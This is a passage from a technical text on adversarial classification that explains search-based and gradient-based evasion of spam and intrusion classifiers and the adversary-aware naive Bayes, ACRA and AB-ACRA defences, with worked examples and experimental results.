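In a neural network or a kernel SVM, the effect of one change can depend on the others, so the attacker can't add up the reductions from each change separately. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) treats the problem as finding the lowest-cost path through a graph. Each node is a version of the input, and each edge is a change the attacker can make, with its cost. The graph can also represent costs that don't add up feature by feature. For example, a single edge can represent buying the aged account together with a matching phone profile.

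Uniform-cost search explores versions in order of total cost, so the first one that gets past the classifier has the lowest cost. This can take too long when there are many possible changes. A* search saves time by adding an estimate of the remaining cost, and it still finds the minimum as long as the estimate is never too high. The designer can speed it up further by multiplying that estimate by, say, 5, which guarantees a cost of at most five times the minimum. Hill climbing keeps only the most promising version at each step, and beam search keeps a fixed number of them. Both are fast, but neither guarantees anything about the cost.

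Kulynych and colleagues tested several of these methods on a Twitter bot detector, using the 41 test accounts it classified as bots. The lowest-cost evasion took 2.2 changes on average. Multiplying the bound by 5 cut the running time about a thousandfold and still found the lowest-cost evasion every time. A random search found evasions with up to 11 times the minimum cost. The detector was a logistic regression, for which a good bound is easy to compute. For non-linear models, the designer often has to estimate the bound, and loses the guarantee if the estimate is too high.

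When features are continuous, the usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that lowers the malicious score f fastest:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − εₜ∇f(xₜ)

where εₜ is the step size. The attack can fail simply because the score is flat around the input, so that the gradient gives no useful direction. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, demonstrated this on SVMs with a radial basis function kernel, which score an input by its closeness to certain training examples. A parameter γ sets how quickly the influence of each example fades with distance. On handwritten digits, raising γ from 0.05 to 0.5 cut the attack's success rate from about 92% to 24%, and accuracy on unaltered digits went up. It looked like free robustness. Then they tried following the gradient of the ratio between the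 top two classes' scores, and the success rate against the SVMs with γ = 0.5 rose to 100%.

There was a similar drop on spam. As γ rose from 0.2 to 100, the share of spam that gradient descent got past the filter fell from 42% to 13%. The ratio method doesn't work with only two classes, so it could not show whether these filters were really harder to evade or gradient descent was getting stuck again.

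A weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Any evasion that a search finds sets an upper limit on the minimum cost of evasion, but a failed search doesn't show that evasion is impossible. A designer who relies on a poor search will overestimate the minimum cost, and may train the classifier on alterations that a competent attacker wouldn't choose. Relying on a poor search can also make tests of the finished classifier misleading.

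*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) shows how large the error can be. A small neural network for detecting network intrusions caught 76% of attacks after Zaro altered them using the gradients of a different model. It caught 22% when the alterations used its own gradients, and 19% when they came from repeated queries of its score. These figures are for the largest alterations tested, which Zaro regards as a stress test rather than a realistic attack, but all three methods had the same limit on the size of the alterations.

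Searches also failed to evade Zaro's two tree-based detectors, but here the detectors really were robust. Zaro checked this by solving the evasion problem exactly, as a mixed-integer programme, on up to 200 examples of each type of attack. For about 99% of them, no alteration within the limit would have evaded detection. Exact search is often too slow to run on every input, but a sample like this is enough to show whether a faster method is missing evasions within the limit.

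## Building an adversary-aware naive Bayes classifier

A designer who can predict how a spammer would alter any given message can also work backwards from a received message to the messages it might originally have been. Dalvi and colleagues built their adversary-aware classifier on this idea. It keeps the ordinary trained naive Bayes model and changes only how the filter scores each message.

### Assumptions

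The method needs five assumptions:

1. Each side knows the other's costs and utilities, and the attacker also knows the trained model.
2. The attacker expects to face plain naive Bayes, with no allowance for attacks.
3. The attacker always makes the best response to plain naive Bayes.
4. Nobody has tampered with the training data.
5. Feature-change costs obey the triangle inequality.

Attackers also leave innocent messages alone.

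The second assumption keeps the problem manageable. If the attacker anticipated the defence too, the designer might look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues thought finding one was intractable in general because there are too many possible classifiers. With just ten words, each either present or absent, there are 1,024 different messages and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to sort them into two classes.

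The first assumption is the hardest to defend. Dalvi and colleagues concede that it is unlikely to hold exactly, but think each side can usually roughly estimate the other's costs and utilities. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) objects that people on both sides of a security problem try to hide this information.

### Deriving the decision rule

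Let x′ be the message that arrives. As with plain naive Bayes, the filter should block it if blocking has the higher expected utility. That gives the condition

P(+) Pᴬ(x′|+) / [P(−) P(x′|−)] > (U(−,−) − U(+,−)) / (U(+,+) − U(−,+))

The only new quantity is Pᴬ(x′|+), the probability that a spam message looks like x′ after the attack. P(+) and P(−) stay the same because the attack doesn't change how common spam is. P(x′|−) also stays the same because nobody alters legitimate mail.

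To find Pᴬ(x′|+), the designer adds up all the ways in which x′ could have come about:

Pᴬ(x′|+) = Σₓ P(x|+) Pᴬ(x′|x, +)

The last factor is the probability that an attacker who starts with x sends x′. Under the assumptions, the designer can predict the attacker's choice exactly. Write A(x) for the message that the attacker sends in place of x. The factor is then 1 if A(x) = x′ and 0 otherwise, so the sum becomes

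Pᴬ(x′|+) = Σ P(x|+), taken over every x for which A(x) = x′

The trained naive Bayes model supplies each P(x|+).

One of the possible originals is x′ itself, if the attacker would have left it unchanged, either because plain naive Bayes already lets it through or because the cheapest camouflage would cost at least as much as the attacker would gain. The effect on the verdict therefore depends on how plain naive Bayes classifies x′.

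| Plain naive Bayes | Cheapest camouflage for x′ | Originals that count | Adversary-aware verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets x′ through | Not needed | x′ and every message disguised as x′ | Let through or block |
| Blocks x′ | Too expensive | x′ only | Block |
| Blocks x′ | Affordable | None | Let through |

The last row looks odd because it makes the filter treat some obvious spam as innocent. If x′ is obviously spam, and disguising it would have been worthwhile for its sender, the assumptions imply that no spammer would have sent it in that form, so Pᴬ(x′|+) is zero.

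The paper's pseudocode contains a misprint. In the line that computes the utility of blocking, U(−,+), the penalty for missing spam, should be U(+,−), the penalty for blocking legitimate mail. With the utilities used in the experiments, the misprint would lower the cut-off on the right-hand side to 1, however large the penalty for blocking legitimate mail. The correct cut-off for the mildest penalty is 5.5.

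### A two-word example

Suppose spam and innocent mail are equally common, and a correct verdict is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The cut-off is then 1, so the filter blocks any message that is more likely to be spam than innocent.

The filter looks for only two words. "Free" occurs in 80% of spam and 10% of innocent mail, and "thesis" occurs in 5% of spam and 60% of innocent mail. The only change the spammer can make is to add "thesis", and they gain more from getting a message through than they lose by adding the word. Multiplying the word probabilities gives the first two columns of figures in this table.

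| Message contains | Share of innocent mail | Share of spam, unaltered | Share of spam, after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Free" only | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Both words | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| "Thesis" only | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Neither word | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Plain naive Bayes blocks only messages that contain "free" but not "thesis". On unaltered mail it catches 76% of the spam and lets through 96% of the innocent mail, so its accuracy is (0.76 + 0.96)/2 = 0.86. The spammer responds by adding "thesis" to every message that the filter would have blocked. The filter then catches no spam, and its accuracy drops to (0 + 0.96)/2 = 0.48, slightly below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

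A spam message with both words may have contained them from the start (0.04), or the spammer may have added "thesis" (0.76). The adversary-aware classifier adds these probabilities to get 0.80, which is more than the 0.06 for innocent mail, so it blocks the message. It lets through messages with only "free", because their probability is 0 for spam and 0.04 for innocent mail. Its accuracy under attack is (0.80 + 0.94)/2 = 0.87.

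That is slightly better than plain naive Bayes did on unaltered mail. Plain naive Bayes had missed the 4% of spam that already contained both words. The attack moves most of the spam into the same group as that 4%, and the new filter catches the whole group.

On unaltered mail, however, the adversary-aware filter catches only that 4%, and its accuracy is (0.04 + 0.94)/2 = 0.49. A message with "free" and no "thesis" is 19 times as common in unaltered spam as in innocent mail, yet the filter lets it through. Because of the zero in the table's last column, the filter assigns zero probability to a spammer sending such a message, so it classifies the message as innocent however strongly "free" indicates spam.

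### Searching for the originals

With two words, the designer can list every possible original message by hand. With 50 yes-or-no words, there are 2⁵⁰ possible messages, about a million billion, which is too many for the filter to run the camouflage algorithm on each one whenever an email arrives. Dalvi and colleagues narrow the search by using the fact that the attacker makes no unnecessary changes.

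If x′ is a minimum-cost camouflage, undoing any one of the attacker's changes must produce a message that plain naive Bayes would block. Otherwise the attacker could have saved the cost of that change. Restoring feature i to an earlier value v is therefore worth considering only if

gap(x′) + log P(v|+)/P(v|−) − log P(xᵢ′|+)/P(xᵢ′|−) > 0

This takes one quick calculation for each value of each feature. For each reversal that passes, the designer runs the camouflage algorithm on the resulting message and checks that the output is x′.

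Dalvi and colleagues then prove that a message partway between an original and its camouflage has the same camouflage. For example, if a spammer turns x into x′ by adding three words, a message that already contained two of them would also become x′. So if undoing several changes together gives an original, undoing any one of them alone also gives an original, and the one-at-a-time check will find it. Every other original can be reached by undoing a combination of the changes that passed the check.

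Let L be the list of reversals that passed, and write x′[i=v] for x′ with feature i restored to v. The total probability of the disguised messages is at least

Σ P(x′[i=v]|+), taken over every reversal in L

and at most

P(x′|+) × [Πᵢ (1 + Σᵥ P(x′[i=v]|+)/P(x′|+)) − 1]

The lower bound counts only originals that differ from x′ in one feature. The upper bound counts every combination of reversals, whether or not it leads to x′. The paper's upper bound leaves out the factor P(x′|+) at the front. Without that factor, the bound for a message with both words in the example above would be 19, which can't be a probability. Including it makes both bounds equal the correct value of 0.76.

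To use the bounds, the designer adds P(x′|+) to each if the attacker would have left x′ unchanged, then puts the results into the decision rule. The filter blocks the message if the lower bound is enough to block it, and lets it through if even the upper bound isn't enough. Otherwise, the designer can check the combinations individually if L is short.

An invented example shows how far apart the bounds can be. A message x′ arrives with two words that a spammer may have swapped in. In spam, each original word is 9 times as common as its synonym, while in innocent mail each synonym is 5 times as common as the original word. The two classes are equally common, and x′ is a fifth as probable in spam as in innocent mail. With the mildest penalty, the cut-off for this ratio is 5.5, so plain naive Bayes lets x′ through. Undoing one swap raises the ratio to 0.2 × 9 × 5 = 9, which plain naive Bayes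 would block, so both reversals are worth considering. Suppose the camouflage algorithm confirms them. The lower bound, which includes x′ itself, is then 0.2 × (1 + 9 + 9) = 3.8, and the filter would let x′ through. The upper bound also includes the message with both swaps undone, which gives 0.2 × (1 + 9 + 9 + 81) = 20, and the filter would block x′. The designer has to check whether x′ is the minimum-cost camouflage for the message with both swaps undone.

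In their experiments, Dalvi and colleagues found that the lower bound worked well on its own. They don't give this reason, but the explanation for added words is simple. Removing one of the added words from a disguised message x′ gives a message x″. Plain naive Bayes blocks x″, or the spammer wouldn't have needed the word. If the word occurs in fewer than half of innocent messages, x″ is also more probable in innocent mail than x′ is. The filter compares P(x″|+) with P(x′|−), which is smaller than P(x″|−), so x″ alone is enough to get x′ blocked. This argument doesn't apply to synonyms, because a synonym can be more common in innocent mail than the word it replaces.

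The bounds also depend on the triangle inequality, which synonym lists can violate. If they do, the one-at-a-time check may miss some originals and the upper bound may be too low. The lower bound still holds because the designer has confirmed every message in it.

The classifier does all this work when a message arrives, and for spam it took less than 5 milliseconds per email in every scenario. The work is much harder with larger models. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, apply the same backward reasoning to a broader range of models, with an attacker whose choices are uncertain. In the simplest version, the designer has to keep the whole training set available while the model is in use and calculate, for every stored input, how likely the attacker was to turn it into the one received. Arce and colleagues consider this storage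 and computation a severe practical limit, and they develop a defence that does the work during training.

### Results on spam

Dalvi and colleagues tested the classifier on two collections of email. Ling-Spam comes from *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, in which Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues combined 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list with 481 spam messages that one of them had received. Email-Data has 789 spam messages and 642 legitimate messages about conferences or jobs. Both collections are narrower than a normal inbox, which probably makes it easier to find words that mark a message as legitimate.

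The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation, splitting each collection into ten parts and testing once on each part after training on the other nine. They chose which words the filter should use by repeatedly adding the word that most improved expected utility. The framework can also penalize the designer for measuring a feature, but checking an email for a word takes almost no computation, so the experiments didn't test this part.

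The spammer followed one of the three cost schemes described earlier, and the designer's penalty for blocking a legitimate message was 10, 100 or 1,000. For comparison, Androutsopoulos and colleagues used 999 for a filter that deletes blocked messages, and 9 for one that returns them and asks the sender to resend them to a private address.

The table gives the results on Ling-Spam. In each cell, the first number is spam missed, out of 481, and the second is legitimate mail blocked, out of 2,412.

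| Filter | Attack | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain naive Bayes | None | 94, 2 | 124, 1 | 165, 1 |
| Plain naive Bayes | Added words | 481, 2 | 481, 1 | 481, 1 |
| Adversary-aware | Added words | 93, 0 | 123, 0 | 164, 0 |
| Plain naive Bayes | Added characters | 477, 2 | 477, 1 | 477, 1 |
| Adversary-aware | Added characters | 94, 0 | 124, 0 | 165, 0 |
| Plain naive Bayes | Synonyms | 408, 2 | 413, 1 | 414, 1 |
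| Adversary-aware | Synonyms | 164, 1 | 196, 0 | 229, 0 |

The baseline is reasonable. With a penalty of 10, plain naive Bayes caught 80% of unaltered spam, close to the rate of up to 78% that Androutsopoulos and colleagues reported with a penalty of 9. The attack allowed up to 20 added words, which was more than it needed. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (*Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, 2018) later found that two added words were enough to get every spam message in Ling-Spam past naive Bayes.

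When the spammer added words or characters, the adversary-aware filter did almost as well as plain naive Bayes had done before the attack. The most likely explanation is that it caught essentially all the disguised spam and missed the messages that plain naive Bayes already let through, which the spammer had therefore left unchanged.

The synonym attack was harder to counter. With a penalty of 10, the adversary-aware filter missed 164 messages, far fewer than the 408 that plain naive Bayes missed but well above the 94 missed on unaltered mail. One possible reason for the remaining gap is that synonyms can make a message look more like innocent mail without creating an unusual combination of words. The comparison with 94 is also uncertain, because the synonym tests counted how often each word occurred, while the tests of the other two attacks recorded only whether it was present, and the paper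 gives just one set of results for unaltered mail.

The adversary-aware filter also blocked fewer legitimate messages than plain naive Bayes. Some legitimate messages look enough like spam for plain naive Bayes to block them, but a spammer who had written them would have disguised them, so the adversary-aware filter lets them through. The evidence for this is weak, because plain naive Bayes blocked only one or two legitimate messages.

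Those few messages can still dominate the overall score. With a penalty of 10, the counts for the added-word attack give an average utility per message of 0.66 for plain naive Bayes and 0.94 for the adversary-aware filter. Almost all the difference comes from catching more spam. With a penalty of 1,000, the averages are 0.32 and 0.89, but about three-fifths of that larger difference comes from a single legitimate message.

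The attacks did more damage on Email-Data, where more than half of the messages are spam. They pushed the average utility of plain naive Bayes below zero, meaning its mistakes outweighed its correct classifications. The adversary-aware filter still caught a large share of the spam. To imitate ordinary drift, Dalvi and colleagues also trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on Email-Data. Both did only slightly worse than when trained on Email-Data.

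### When the spammer does something else

All of these single-round tests used the attack that the filter assumed. The simulated spammer used the same camouflage algorithm as the designer, with the same costs, against the same naive Bayes model. The results show that the filter can undo an attack it predicts correctly, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform against real spammers, who may have different costs or may not adapt.

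Dalvi and colleagues report no results for the adversary-aware filter on unaltered mail, but their other figures allow an estimate. With a penalty of 10, plain naive Bayes blocked 387 of the 481 spam messages before the attack and none after the spammer added words. The spammer therefore had a camouflage worth using for each of those 387 messages. If they arrived unaltered, a filter that used the same words and followed the formula exactly would set Pᴬ(x′|+) to zero for each of them and let them all through. It would miss at least 80% of the spam, compared with 20% for plain naive Bayes.

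This matters because real mail comes from many senders. Some spammers will disguise their messages, while others will keep sending old ones that still reach people with different filters. The adversary-aware filter could block the disguised messages but let the old ones through.

A spammer can also defeat the filter by adding more good words than necessary. Suppose a message's log odds are 2.5 above the threshold and each good word lowers them by 1. The smallest camouflage that works adds three words, which leaves the message 0.5 below the threshold. Removing any of the three would push it back above, so the adversary-aware filter can recognise the disguise. If the spammer adds a fourth word to be safe, the message is 1.5 below the threshold, and removing one word still leaves it 0.5 below. It is no longer the smallest working camouflage for any original, so the filter counts only x′ itself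 and lets the message through, as plain naive Bayes would. The fourth word is no harder to add than the others. Li and Vorobeychik's attacker, who keeps making changes to gain a safety margin, might do this without knowing that the defence exists.

Ties cause a similar problem. When every word has the same cost, several sets of words may tie for the lowest total cost, but A(x) contains only one of them. A spammer who picks another set may send a message that the filter doesn't connect with any original. A designer can fix this by counting every lowest-cost camouflage as possible. Unaltered spam and unnecessary extra words require a broader fix, replacing the zeros and ones in Pᴬ(x′|x, +) with probabilities.

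## Allowing for uncertainty about the attacker

Dalvi and colleagues' classifier lets obvious spam through because it assigns zero probability to a spammer sending it undisguised. This follows from the assumption that the designer knows the spammer's costs, gains and beliefs exactly. Adversarial risk analysis describes them with probability distributions instead. The designer solves the attacker's problem many times, each time with values drawn from these distributions, and estimates each attack's probability from how often it is the attacker's best choice. The designer then uses these probabilities to pick the verdict with the highest expected utility.

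### The case against common knowledge

Game theory usually assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's utilities and beliefs, and knows that the other side knows its own. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, object that game-theoretic solutions are often sensitive to errors in this knowledge. They also argue that game theory tends to lead to expensive protection, because it assumes the opponent will do as much damage as possible. They admit that none of their objections is decisive.

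The alternative supports only the defender, who may be uncertain in three ways. The outcome may be uncertain even after both sides have acted, since a reader may or may not open the spam. The defender may not know the attacker's utilities, beliefs or resources. The defender may not even know how the attacker makes decisions, such as whether a spammer calculates the best disguise or just resends last month's message.

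When the defender moves first and the attacker sees the move, adversarial risk analysis gives the same decision as a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which the attacker belongs to one of several types with known probabilities. It also provides a procedure for working out those types and probabilities.

### The ACRA rule

Naveiro and colleagues applied this idea to classification and called the result ACRA. They start from the same sum over possible originals as Dalvi and colleagues. The filter blocks a message x′ when

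P(+) Σₓ P(x|+) Pᴬ(x′|x, +) / [P(−) P(x′|−)] > (U(−,−) − U(+,−)) / (U(+,+) − U(−,+))

The only change is to Pᴬ(x′|x, +), the probability that a spammer who starts with x sends x′, which can now take any value from 0 to 1. If the designer knew everything about the attacker, this probability would always be 0 or 1. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* points out that the rule would then reduce to the one from Dalvi and colleagues.

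### The two-word example with an uncertain attack

In the two-word example, "free" suggests spam, "thesis" suggests innocent mail, and the spammer can add "thesis" to a message that contains only "free". Suppose the designer thinks the spammer does this with probability a. The filter blocks a message that is more likely to be spam than innocent.

| Message contains | Share of innocent mail | Share of spam | Blocked when |
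|---|---|---|---|
| "Free" only | 0.04 | 0.76(1 − a) | a < 0.947 |
| Both words | 0.06 | 0.04 + 0.76a | a > 0.026 |

For any a between about 0.026 and 0.947, the filter blocks both kinds of message. It catches the 80% of spam that contains "free", with or without "thesis", and lets through 90% of innocent mail. Its accuracy is (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85 whether or not the attack happens, because adding "thesis" only moves spam from one blocked group to the other.

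| Filter | Accuracy if no spammer adds "thesis" | Accuracy if every spammer does |
|---|---|---|
| Plain naive Bayes | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Certain of the attack | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Uncertain (a from 0.026 to 0.947) | 0.85 | 0.85 |

A classifier that allows for uncertainty about the attacker is one or two points less accurate than one built on a correct guess, but more than 35 points more accurate than one built on a wrong guess. The designer only needs reason to believe that some spammers adapt and some don't, not a good estimate of a.

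The example makes it easy to block both groups because it treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If blocking innocent mail is worse, the filter needs stronger evidence. With a cut-off of 5.5 instead of 1, it blocks both groups only when a is between about 0.38 and 0.71. With a cut-off above 8, no value of a makes it block both. At a cut-off of 10 and a = 0.5, it blocks neither, because allowing for an attack splits the expected spam between the two groups and leaves too little evidence in each.

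### Simulating the attacker

In practice the designer has to estimate a separate probability for each original and each possible disguise. ACRA does this by imagining a spammer who compares every version x′ that could be sent. If the spammer thinks the filter will block x′ with probability p(x′), the expected utility of sending it is

p(x′) U(+,+) + (1 − p(x′)) U(−,+)

where U is the spammer's utility after paying for the changes. Naveiro and colleagues set this utility to exp(ρ(Y − B)), where Y is the gain or loss from the verdict, B is the cost of the changes and ρ measures the spammer's taste for risk. They used these distributions in their spam experiment:

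| Unknown quantity | Distribution |
|---|---|
| Gain if the message gets through | Gamma, mean 5, variance 0.01 |
| Loss if the filter blocks it | Gamma, mean 5, variance 0.01 |
| Cost of adding a word | Uniform from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Taste for risk, ρ | Uniform from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Spammer's belief that the filter will block x′ | Beta, mean r, variance kΔ |

A gamma distribution covers positive numbers and a beta distribution covers probabilities. Δ is the largest variance for which the beta distribution has a single peak. Above that limit, the designer would assume that spammers are nearly sure of being blocked or nearly sure of getting through, with few in between. The setting k, from 0 to 1, represents how unsure the designer is about the spammer's beliefs.

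The simulation then has three steps:

1. Draw a value for every unknown quantity, which gives one fully specified spammer.
2. Find the version of x with the highest expected utility for that spammer.
3. Repeat this K times. The share of spammers who choose x′ is the estimate of Pᴬ(x′|x, +).

With ρ and the cost both at 0.5, adding a word multiplies the spammer's utility by exp(−0.25) = 0.78, so the word is worth adding only if it raises the message's chance of getting through by a bit more than a quarter. A 10% chance would have to rise to about 13%. A 90% chance can't rise by that proportion, so the spammer does better to leave such a message unchanged.

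The simulation also spreads its predictions when two disguises are nearly tied. Suppose a spammer can add either of two words that they would be equally reluctant to add, and the designer's best guess is that the filter would block the message 30% of the time with one and 32% with the other. A designer who claimed to know the spammer's beliefs would predict the first word every time. In the simulation, only slightly more than half of the spammers choose it if k is around 0.2, so the filter accounts for both disguises. The simulation gives some probability to spammers who add an extra word to be safe, provided that the designer allows enough added words and the extra word lowers the risk enough to be worth adding.

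*Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* describes a simpler attacker, who values getting through at 1 and being blocked at 0, however much effort the disguise takes. This attacker picks the version of the attack that they think is least likely to be blocked. The designer has to specify only the distribution of the attacker's beliefs, but the model can no longer predict that an attack won't happen because it takes too much effort.

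### Where the beliefs about beliefs stop

The spammer's belief about being blocked is the hardest quantity to specify. It depends on what the spammer thinks the designer will do, which depends on what the spammer thinks the designer expects of spammers, and so on. Researchers call this level-k thinking. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the opponent, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 opponent, and a level-2 player responds to a level-1 opponent. According to Banks and colleagues, experiments suggest that people rarely go beyond level 2 except in highly structured games such as chess. Banks and colleagues recommend ending this chain of reasoning when the analyst has no more information and using a non-informative distribution from there on.

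ACRA, by Naveiro and colleagues, stops sooner. It centres the spammer's belief on r, the probability that the designer would assign to x′ being spam, and uses the beta distribution to represent the uncertainty around r. To calculate r, they assume that every spam message that could have become x′ did so, add up the probabilities of those messages, and compare the total with the probability of x′ as innocent mail.

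This shortcut has a large effect in the two-word example. The value of r is 0.80/(0.80 + 0.06) = 0.93 for a message with both words and 0.76/(0.76 + 0.04) = 0.95 for a message with only "free". The simulated spammer therefore expects that the filter is likely to treat the message as spam either way, and sees little benefit in adding "thesis". With the distributions in the table and k = 0.1, the spammer adds it roughly half the time, which puts a well within the range where the filter blocks both groups.

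If the designer instead assumes, as Dalvi and colleagues did, that spammers expect plain naive Bayes, virtually every simulated spammer adds "thesis", because plain naive Bayes gives a message with both words only a 40% probability of being spam. The estimate of a is then close to 1, and the filter goes back to letting through messages with only "free". Putting distributions on the gains and costs doesn't help, because virtually all the simulated spammers still add "thesis".

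A more reliable remedy is to model uncertainty about how spammers decide explicitly. Banks and colleagues let the analyst mix several kinds of opponent, for instance by assigning a probability of one third to each of three ways of reasoning. In the example, assuming that 10% of spammers never adapt is enough. Then *a* can't exceed 0.9, so the filter blocks both groups.

### Results on spam

Naveiro and colleagues tested ACRA on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam. The filter recorded whether each of 54 words was present, and the spammer could add at most one of them. The researchers trained on 75% of the emails, tested on the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The simulated spammer knew the true probability of being blocked, and its gains and costs equaled the averages that ACRA assumed.

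The table gives average results when both kinds of error count equally, with k = 0.1 and K = 1,000. The figures for unaltered mail come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020), which used the same collection and the same number of splits.

| Filter | Mail | Accuracy | Innocent mail blocked | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain naive Bayes | Unaltered | 0.886 | 6.8% | 19% |
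| Plain naive Bayes | Attacked | 0.761 | 6.8% | 50% |
| ACRA | Attacked | 0.919 | 1.9% | 17.7% |

Both papers report that naive Bayes blocked 0.680 of innocent mail, which must be a misprint for 0.068. About 61% of the emails are innocent, so a filter that blocked 68% of those innocent emails could not be 88.6% accurate.

ACRA clearly protects against this attack, but that doesn't show that it is also more accurate on unaltered mail. Naveiro and colleagues claim that it outperforms naive Bayes on both attacked and unaltered mail, but they compare ACRA's 0.919 on attacked mail with naive Bayes's 0.886 on unaltered mail. This comparison is misleading because, in the two-word example, the filter that was certain of the attack also scored higher in this kind of comparison, yet did far worse than naive Bayes on unaltered mail.

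The error rates suggest that the same thing could happen here. About 85% of ACRA's advantage over naive Bayes on unaltered mail comes from blocking fewer innocent messages. As Naveiro and colleagues explain, spammers in their model rarely leave a message unaltered, so ACRA, like the filter from Dalvi and colleagues, lets more suspicious-looking messages through. That would also help undisguised spam get through, so a designer should test ACRA on unaltered mail before using it.

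Naveiro and colleagues also let the spammer add as many as two words and tried two more collections. To save time, ACRA drew a sample of the possible originals half the size of the full set.

| Collection | Naive Bayes, attacked | ACRA, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 0.724 | 0.904 |
| Enron-Spam | 0.534 | 0.824 |
| Ling-Spam | 0.800 | 0.958 |

On Enron-Spam, naive Bayes missed all the spam, while ACRA missed 30.5% of it and blocked 13.2% of legitimate mail. This is a large improvement, but few offices would accept a filter that blocks so much legitimate mail.

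### When the spammer's beliefs differ from the assumed ones

A classifier that assumes exact knowledge of the attacker should perform worse when that knowledge is wrong than one that allows for uncertainty. To test this, Naveiro and colleagues compared ACRA with a game-theoretic version that assumed a single value for the spammer's beliefs about being blocked. They then tested both filters against spammers whose beliefs varied randomly around that value.

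When the spammers' beliefs stayed close to the assumed value, ACRA performed about as well as the game-theoretic filter if ACRA assumed little uncertainty, but worse if it assumed a lot. When beliefs varied widely, the game-theoretic filter lost more accuracy than ACRA did. ACRA's accuracy stayed above 0.89 for every combination of assumed and actual variation.

These spammers drew their beliefs from a beta distribution, the same family that ACRA assumes. This could have favoured ACRA, so the researchers repeated the test with uniformly distributed errors. ACRA again held up better, and its accuracy stayed above 0.87.

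In both tests, though, the errors were centred on the designer's guess, so the designer was right on average. The spammers also had the gains and costs that the designer assumed, and were limited to the attack that the designer assumed. The tests are good evidence that ACRA tolerates imprecise beliefs about the attacker, but they don't show what happens when those beliefs are systematically wrong.

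### Computing cost

ACRA does all this computation when a message arrives. For each possible original, it runs K simulations, each of which compares all the versions the spammer could send. If the spammer can add one word, there are at most 55 possible originals, the message itself plus one for each of the up to 54 words it contains. If the spammer can add two, the number of possible originals grows with the square of the number of words. If the spammer can change any of the 54 words, the number reaches 2⁵⁴.

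Sampling the originals reduces computation but lowers accuracy. On Spambase with one added word, accuracy fell from 0.919 with the full set of originals to 0.905 with a sample half that size, 0.885 with a quarter and 0.841 with a tenth. The filter can also stop early once the estimated total exceeds the blocking threshold by two standard deviations. With half the originals and early stopping, the typical message took half as long, and the average speed-up was 5.3 times because the filter could decide on some messages after a few draws. In a separate test without early stopping, spreading the computation over a 16-core processor made it almost five times as fast.

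A designer can also reduce K, but then a rare attack may never appear in the simulation and so get a probability of zero. Naveiro and colleagues suggest adding one to the count for every possible attack. This avoids zeros, but the designer still has to allow for spammers who don't adapt. In the two-word example, the filter blocks messages with only "free" if at least about 5.3% of spammers leave them unchanged. With 1,000 simulations and two options, adding one to each count guarantees each option a probability of only 0.1%.

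### AB-ACRA: extending the method to other classifiers

ACRA requires P(x|+), the probability of seeing a whole input among malicious ones. Naive Bayes provides this, but logistic regression and most neural networks estimate only P(+|x), the probability that a given input is malicious. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues avoid this requirement in *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks* (*Statistical Science*, 2024; first released in 2020 as the preprint *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach*). Their method, AB-ACRA, samples likely original inputs instead and works with any classifier that gives probabilities.

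The sampling uses approximate Bayesian computation, which replaces a probability that is hard to calculate with trial and error:

1. Draw an input x from clean data.
2. Simulate what would happen to it, using random draws for the attacker's gains, costs and beliefs.
3. Keep x if the result is close enough to the input x′ that actually arrived. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat until there are N originals, x₁ to x_N.

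The designer then runs the ordinary classifier on these originals and averages the results:

P(+|x′) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ P(+|xₙ)

The designer never has to write down the probability of an attack, only to simulate one.

The averaging step assumes that an input's class depends only on its original form, an assumption that Arce and colleagues state for defences of this kind. This assumption isn't quite right when attackers alter only malicious inputs, because the alteration is then a sign of malice. In the two-word example with a = 0.5, averaging gives a message containing both words a 0.84 probability of being spam, while the exact probability is 0.42/(0.42 + 0.06) = 0.875.

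The same assumption has an advantage on unaltered mail. Suppose the designer is certain that every spammer adds "thesis". For a message with only "free", ACRA's exact rule gives a spam probability of zero. Averaging gives 0.95, because the only possible original is the message itself, which the ordinary classifier still classifies as spam. A designer who prefers the exact rule can record whether each simulated input was malicious and use the malicious share of the inputs kept as the spam probability, but must then guard against probabilities of zero again.

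The number of features is the main limit on approximate Bayesian computation. With many features, a simulated attack almost never produces something close to x′, so the designer must discard a huge number of draws for each one kept. Accepting looser matches saves time but brings in originals that have little to do with x′. Arce and colleagues say the method scales poorly for this reason.

They also tested simplified defences that infer the original image at the time of classification, weighting stored training images instead of sampling. On handwritten digits, an undefended network was 96% accurate on unaltered images and 6% accurate under a strong gradient attack. Two versions of the defence scored 81% and 77% under the same attack, but only 89% and 87% on unaltered images. Arce and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to too much averaging. For large-scale problems, Gallego and colleagues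 also move the defence's computation into training.

### Setting the priors and checking them

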